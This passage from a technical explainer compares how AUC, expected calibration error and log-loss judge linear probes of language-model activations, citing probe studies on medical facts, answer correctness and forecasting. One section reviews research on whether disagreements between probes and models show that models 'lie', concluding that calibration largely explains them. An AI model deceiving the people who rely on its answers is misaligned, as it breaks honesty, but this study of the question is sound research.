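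The size of the penalty then sets the probabilities. Suppose that, of 200 training activations, the positive ones project to +1 along the probe's direction and the negative ones to −1. Logistic regression software often minimises w²/2 plus C times the total log-loss, where w is the weight and a larger C means a weaker penalty. With C = 1, the best weight is 3.9 and the outputs are 0.98 and 0.02. With C = 100, the best weight is 7.8 and the outputs are 0.9996 and 0.0004. If 10% of new activations fall on the wrong side, both probes have an accuracy of 90%, but the log-loss is 0.41 for the first and 0.78 for the second. The second probe therefore scores worse than a coin flip, which has a log-loss of 0.69, because of a setting the researcher may never have thought about.

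Probe studies often have fewer examples than weights, so the training data are almost always linearly separable. For instance, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. They had 800 training texts, while the activations of their four language models had between 2,304 and 4,096 dimensions.

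More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even when a logistic model generated the labels and the examples far outnumber the weights. The result extends to other S-shaped output functions that are symmetric and flatten out in the same way as the logistic function. But the paper also includes an output function and a matching loss that make the classifier underconfident at some probabilities.

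Estimation error can make a probe overconfident. Training gets each weight slightly wrong, and on a new activation these errors add up to an amount unrelated to the label. Suppose the true log-odds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the errors add an independent normal amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Activations with fitted log-odds of 2 then have true log-odds of only 1.6 on average, because high fitted values tend to include positive errors. The probe gives these activations a probability of 0.88, but only about 80% of them are positive. The errors are larger when the probe has many weights per training example.

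A difference-of-means direction has no probability scale. In the earlier example, (2, −1) with a threshold of 2.5, one activation scored 4, which is 1.5 above the threshold, and the logistic function turns 1.5 into 0.82. If the researcher first shrinks the direction to a length of 1, the same activation is 0.67 above the threshold and the output is 0.66. The log-loss would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of length. Yet the direction can be as good as a trained one. Across four models and four styles of writing, Mishra and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.724 for difference-of-means directions and 0.721 for logistic regression.

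The rule for deciding when to stop training also affects calibration. A researcher who keeps the version of the probe with the best validation AUC selects only for ranking, so the scale of the probe's outputs can drift without affecting the choice. Choosing by lowest validation log-loss also selects for calibration.

### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

If only the scale is wrong, a small correction can fix it. *Platt scaling* takes the probe's score s and fits a new logistic curve on separate labelled examples:

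p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + c)))

The researcher chooses a and c to minimise log-loss. The number a stretches or compresses the log-odds, and c shifts them all by the same amount. *Temperature scaling* is simpler and divides the log-odds by a single number T. For the tripled probe, the best value is T = 3. As long as a and T are positive, neither method changes AUC, and only Platt scaling can change accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Correcting for a new base rate is a special case of Platt scaling with a = 1. Platt scaling also turns scores from a difference-of-means direction into probabilities, so that the direction can be compared with other probes by log-loss.

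These corrections can't fix ranking mistakes. On a statistics question about p-values, one of Mishra and colleagues' probes scored the wrong answer 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249. The log-loss on the right answer fell from 5.8 to 1.4, but the wrong answer still scored higher.

Calibration depends on a model's activations as well as on how researchers fit the probe, so the best fitting method can vary between models. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* tested training losses designed to improve calibration in 15 combinations of image model and dataset, retraining only a linear classifier on top of each model. No loss worked best in every combination, and the results differed by type of model. With DINOv2, retraining gave little reliable improvement over temperature scaling. With CLIP,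 any gains came from a loss that directly penalised the gap between confidence and accuracy. A badly calibrated probe may therefore be evidence of how a model arranges information, but a raw calibration figure doesn't separate the effect of the activations from the effect of the fitting.

### Rankings that reverse in practice

Studies of calibration usually report the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Examples are grouped by output into bins, often ten of equal width. The ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean output and its share of positives, weighted by the number of examples in each bin. The tripled probe has a gap of 0.214 in each of its two bins, so its ECE is 0.214, while the original probe's is zero.

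A probe that always outputs the base rate has an ECE of zero. ECE is therefore not a strictly proper score, and choosing probes by ECE alone could favour one that has learned nothing from the activations.

In Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, the winner by AUC and the winner by ECE were different. The study predicted whether a language model's answer to a question was correct, using five models, seven datasets and 19 kinds of input to a linear probe. Each dataset supplied roughly 1,000 questions, of which 80% were for training. The inputs included:

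- the mean activation across layers and tokens
- the "lookback ratio", which measures how much each attention head attends to the prompt compared with the text generated so far
- "internal variance", which consists of three numbers: two for how much the activations vary across layers and one for how uncertain the model is about its next word

The table shows average results, with ranks among the 19 in brackets. The last two columns cover only Qwen-3-8B, with probes trained on one dataset and tested on another.

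| Input to the probe | AUC, same dataset | ECE, same dataset | AUC, similar questions | AUC, different type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.828 (1st) | 0.227 (8th) | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 (2nd) | 0.208 (3rd) | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 (7th) | 0.154 (1st) | 0.760 | 0.746 |

On the same dataset, the mean activation beat internal variance by 0.072 in AUC but lost to it by 0.073 in ECE. The ranking reverses between the two metrics, although the comparison is between sets of inputs for one task, not between two concepts. Internal variance would not necessarily win on log-loss, which rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

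The fitting procedure may explain much of the reversal. The probe has four adjustable values with internal variance but thousands with the mean activation, and there are only about 800 training examples, so the mean-activation probe is much more likely to be overconfident. But even a probe with few weights can be badly calibrated. The entropy probe, which uses a single number, had an ECE of 0.326. Srey and colleagues used validation AUC to decide when to stop training. For a one-number probe, every positive weight gives the same ranking and therefore the same AUC, so training could have stopped long before the weight and constant reached sensible values.

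The AUC ranking reversed when the probes moved to a different type of question, such as from trivia to multiple choice. Internal variance, which had been the best calibrated on the original data, came first, and the lookback ratio fell almost to chance. But good calibration didn't guarantee good transfer. The lookback ratio had the third-best ECE on the original data, and the probe with the second-best, which used the model's ten highest word probabilities, reached an AUC of only 0.588 on different types of question. Srey and colleagues also report that a high AUC did not ensure a low ECE under transfer, although some inputs with few dimensions stayed comparatively stable.

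Improving the probabilities needn't improve the ranking. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) estimated partway through a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be correct. One version of their method calibrated a single confidence score and updated the estimate as the reasoning went on. It had a better Brier score than a moving average of the scores in all nine settings, but its AUC was below that of the best standard method in eight. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, its Brier score was better by 0.182 and its AUC was lower by 0.107. The two comparisons used different baselines, so they don't show Brier score and AUC ranking the same two methods in opposite orders.

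### When the probabilities are part of the claim

Calibration matters more when a researcher presents the probe's output as the model's degree of belief. An output of 0.96 then means that the model is nearly certain. If only 75% of statements with that output are true, the researcher's claim is wrong as it stands. An AUC of 0.75, or even a much higher one, would not support the claim, because it is about probabilities and AUC measures only ranking.

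*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with the confidence that a model states in words, and AUC would miss the main difference between them. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which built the main model, an 8-billion-parameter forecaster. The model answered 302 questions about news events ten times each, and a probe predicted whether each answer would prove correct. The probe combined activations from the whole chain of reasoning before applying a linear readout, so it was more flexible than the linear probes described so far.

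On the main test, the probe and the model's stated confidence had almost the same AUC, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe had a lower expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 75% it was right only 44% of the time. The probe also had a lower ECE on questions from two other sources, at 0.064 compared with 0.089 on sports and 0.140 compared with 0.178 on Al Jazeera news. ECE separated the two methods on the main test, but it did not reverse their ranking because their AUCs were practically tied.

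The same study also compared probes that read the same model and predicted the same labels but combined the activations differently. One type used a weighted average over tokens, with learned weights. It separated right answers from wrong ones well but was consistently overconfident. Another averaged products of activation features over tokens. It separated the answers about as well and was much better calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues chose the second type for their main comparison. They saved the version of each probe with the lowest validation log-loss and applied no recalibration. They regard the Brier score as a more reliable summary of calibration than ECE, because a probe that does little better than chance can easily get a low ECE.

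On two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, probes beat stated confidence on both AUC and ECE. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe had an AUC of 0.768 against 0.669 for stated confidence, and an ECE of 0.054 against 0.287. For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUC was 0.783 against 0.691, and the ECE was 0.102 against 0.255. The calibration advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash was more secure than the AUC advantage. That model's reasoning often contained a draft of the answer, and when the researchers removed those cases, the confidence interval for the AUC advantage included zero.

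These comparisons don't show that the stated confidence contains less information than the probe, because a correction might fix its scale too. The study's mathematics experiment included such a correction. It used a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence, and tested it on 580 answers to competition problems. The probe had an AUC of 0.929, and no other confidence measure exceeded 0.865. But after isotonic recalibration, the stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.125 against the probe's 0.143. The ranking did reverse here, since the probe was better at separating right from wrong answers but its probabilities were less well calibrated. The size of the ECE gap is uncertain, because the paper gives the difference as 0.040 although the two figures differ by 0.018.

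Calibration also affects whether a disagreement between a probe and a model's answer looks like deception. Earlier studies had found that probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers concluded that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are small by today's standards. They compared the probability that each model gave to an answer with the output of a linear probe on its final layer, using three question datasets. On GPT-J, the accuracies were:

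| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true or false statements) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that better calibration largely explained the probes' advantage. In many disagreements, the model was confident and wrong while the probe was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare, except on CREAK. A miscalibrated probe would have made these two kinds of disagreement harder to tell apart. For example, tripling the log-odds turns an unsure 0.75 into a confident 0.964, which would make an ordinary mistake by the model look like a lie.

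The probes did better on both accuracy and calibration, so the two measures gave the same ranking. Calibration doesn't fully explain the gap in accuracy on CREAK, which was more than 20 points. Part of that gap could come from a shifted threshold, if GPT-J leaned towards "true" for nearly everything, as probe P did in the earlier ten-statement example. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers were more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

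### Does one readout work everywhere?

Another argument for penalising bad calibration is that a probe's threshold should stay the same across datasets. A language model's later layers have fixed weights, so a layer that used a truth direction couldn't refit its threshold whenever the style of the text changed. A probe that needs a new threshold for each dataset is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents truth as a position along that direction.

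Mishra and colleagues tested this on medical facts written in four styles. They took 500 questions from a US medical licensing exam, paired each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and colloquial internet writing. They trained each probe on the textbook versions of 400 facts and tested it on all four versions of the other 100. The mean AUC was 0.775 on textbook prose and an average of 0.095 lower on the other styles, so the probes kept much of their ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

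The thresholds were far less stable. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that maximised the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' questions, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text. Half of the answers in every test set were correct, so a change in the base rate can't explain this. On clinical notes, a probe on Gemma-3-4B classified nearly every answer as incorrect at the usual threshold of 0.5, so its F1 score was 0.191. At its best threshold, the score was 0.605.

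These thresholds somewhat exaggerate the instability. The researchers chose each one on only 200 texts, the same texts they used for scoring. For Llama, moving from 0.5 to the best threshold raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, so a wide range of thresholds did almost equally well. Overconfident outputs also crowd near 0 and 1, where a small change in the log-odds barely changes the probability.

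The model could also still use a direction whose scores shift between styles. Suppose true and false statements score +2 and −2 on average in textbook prose, but −4 and −8 in colloquial text. A layer with a fixed threshold of 0 would classify all the colloquial statements as false. But true statements still score 4 points higher than false ones, and the activation probably also encodes the style, so a later layer could use both to adjust the threshold. The findings therefore count against the claim that one fixed threshold separates true from false everywhere, but not against the weaker claim that truth raises the score within each style.

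### Recalibrating every rival in the same way

One compromise is to recalibrate all the rivals by the same method on separate data, then compare their log-losses. A probe would then no longer get a worse proper score because it had a weak penalty on its weights or no scale. After temperature scaling, the tripled probe would return to a log-loss of 0.562 and beat the weaker rival's 0.673. This comparison also keeps information that AUC discards, since log-loss can still distinguish probes that are certain about different shares of the examples.

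The procedure needs separate examples for training the probes, fitting the corrections and testing. Taking the calibration examples from the test set makes the comparison noisier, and halving the test set raises the standard error of every comparison by about 40%. The researcher can recover most of the lost precision by fitting the correction on one half and testing on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results.

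Fitting the correction also adds error. Estimating the two numbers in Platt scaling from n calibration examples adds about 1/n to the expected log-loss, as long as n is reasonably large. With 100 examples, that is about 0.01, which is trivial beside the 0.298 that the tripled probe gains. But if two probes were already well calibrated and differ by only 0.005, it could change which one scores better. Temperature scaling adds about half as much error but can't correct a shifted threshold.

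Isotonic regression is riskier than Platt scaling because it is more flexible and can output exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the true share of positives among the highest scores is 90%. The top five calibration examples will all be positive 59% of the time, and isotonic regression will then output 1 for every new activation that scores as high. A single negative test example in that range makes the log-loss infinite. Platt scaling doesn't have this problem, so it is safer for comparing log-losses on small datasets.

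Mishra and colleagues tested both methods by fitting the corrections on half of the held-out texts and calculating ECE on the other half. They did this for each of the four models and four styles. The table shows averages over the models, with the AUC for comparison.

| Style | AUC | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt | ECE after isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
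| Patient's question | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.708 | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The probes had a much higher AUC on patients' questions than on clinical notes, but their raw probabilities were slightly worse calibrated on the questions, as measured by ECE. We can't tell from this study whether AUC and ECE would rank rival probes differently, because it measured ECE only for logistic regression and not for the difference-of-means directions.

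The paper's suggested explanation for isotonic regression's worse results is overfitting. But on textbook prose, the two methods did almost equally well with the same number of examples. The large gap on the other styles would be expected if the corrections were fitted on textbook prose and then applied to those styles, which is consistent with the description of the protocol. If so, the table partly measures how badly a correction transfers, and fresh calibration data in each style might have helped isotonic regression considerably.

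After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style had an ECE below 0.05, the usual standard for good calibration. That standard is hard to meet with only 100 texts in each half of the held-out set. If a perfectly calibrated probe spread 100 outputs evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.10. The textbook figure of 0.086 therefore provides little evidence of remaining miscalibration. The raw figures are much too large to be due to chance alone.

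Recalibrating on every new dataset also hides the instability discussed above. A researcher can avoid this by reporting log-loss on the new data twice, once with the correction fitted on the original data and once with a correction fitted on the new data. Suppose the researcher applies the 0.75-or-0.25 probe to a new dataset with the same base rate, where all its log-odds fall by 2 but it ranks examples as well as before. Its rival outputs 0.7 or 0.3 and is calibrated on both datasets.

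| Probe | AUC on new data | Log-loss, original correction | Log-loss, fresh correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or 0.25, shifted | 0.75 | 0.918 | 0.562 |
| 0.7 or 0.3, stable | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

The shifted probe loses with the original correction, because it calls every activation negative, but it wins with a fresh correction. It is the better probe if the claim is that the concept can be read from the activations in each dataset, and its poor calibration shouldn't count against it. The stable probe is the stronger candidate if a single readout is supposed to give the model's degree of belief in both datasets, even though its AUC is lower.
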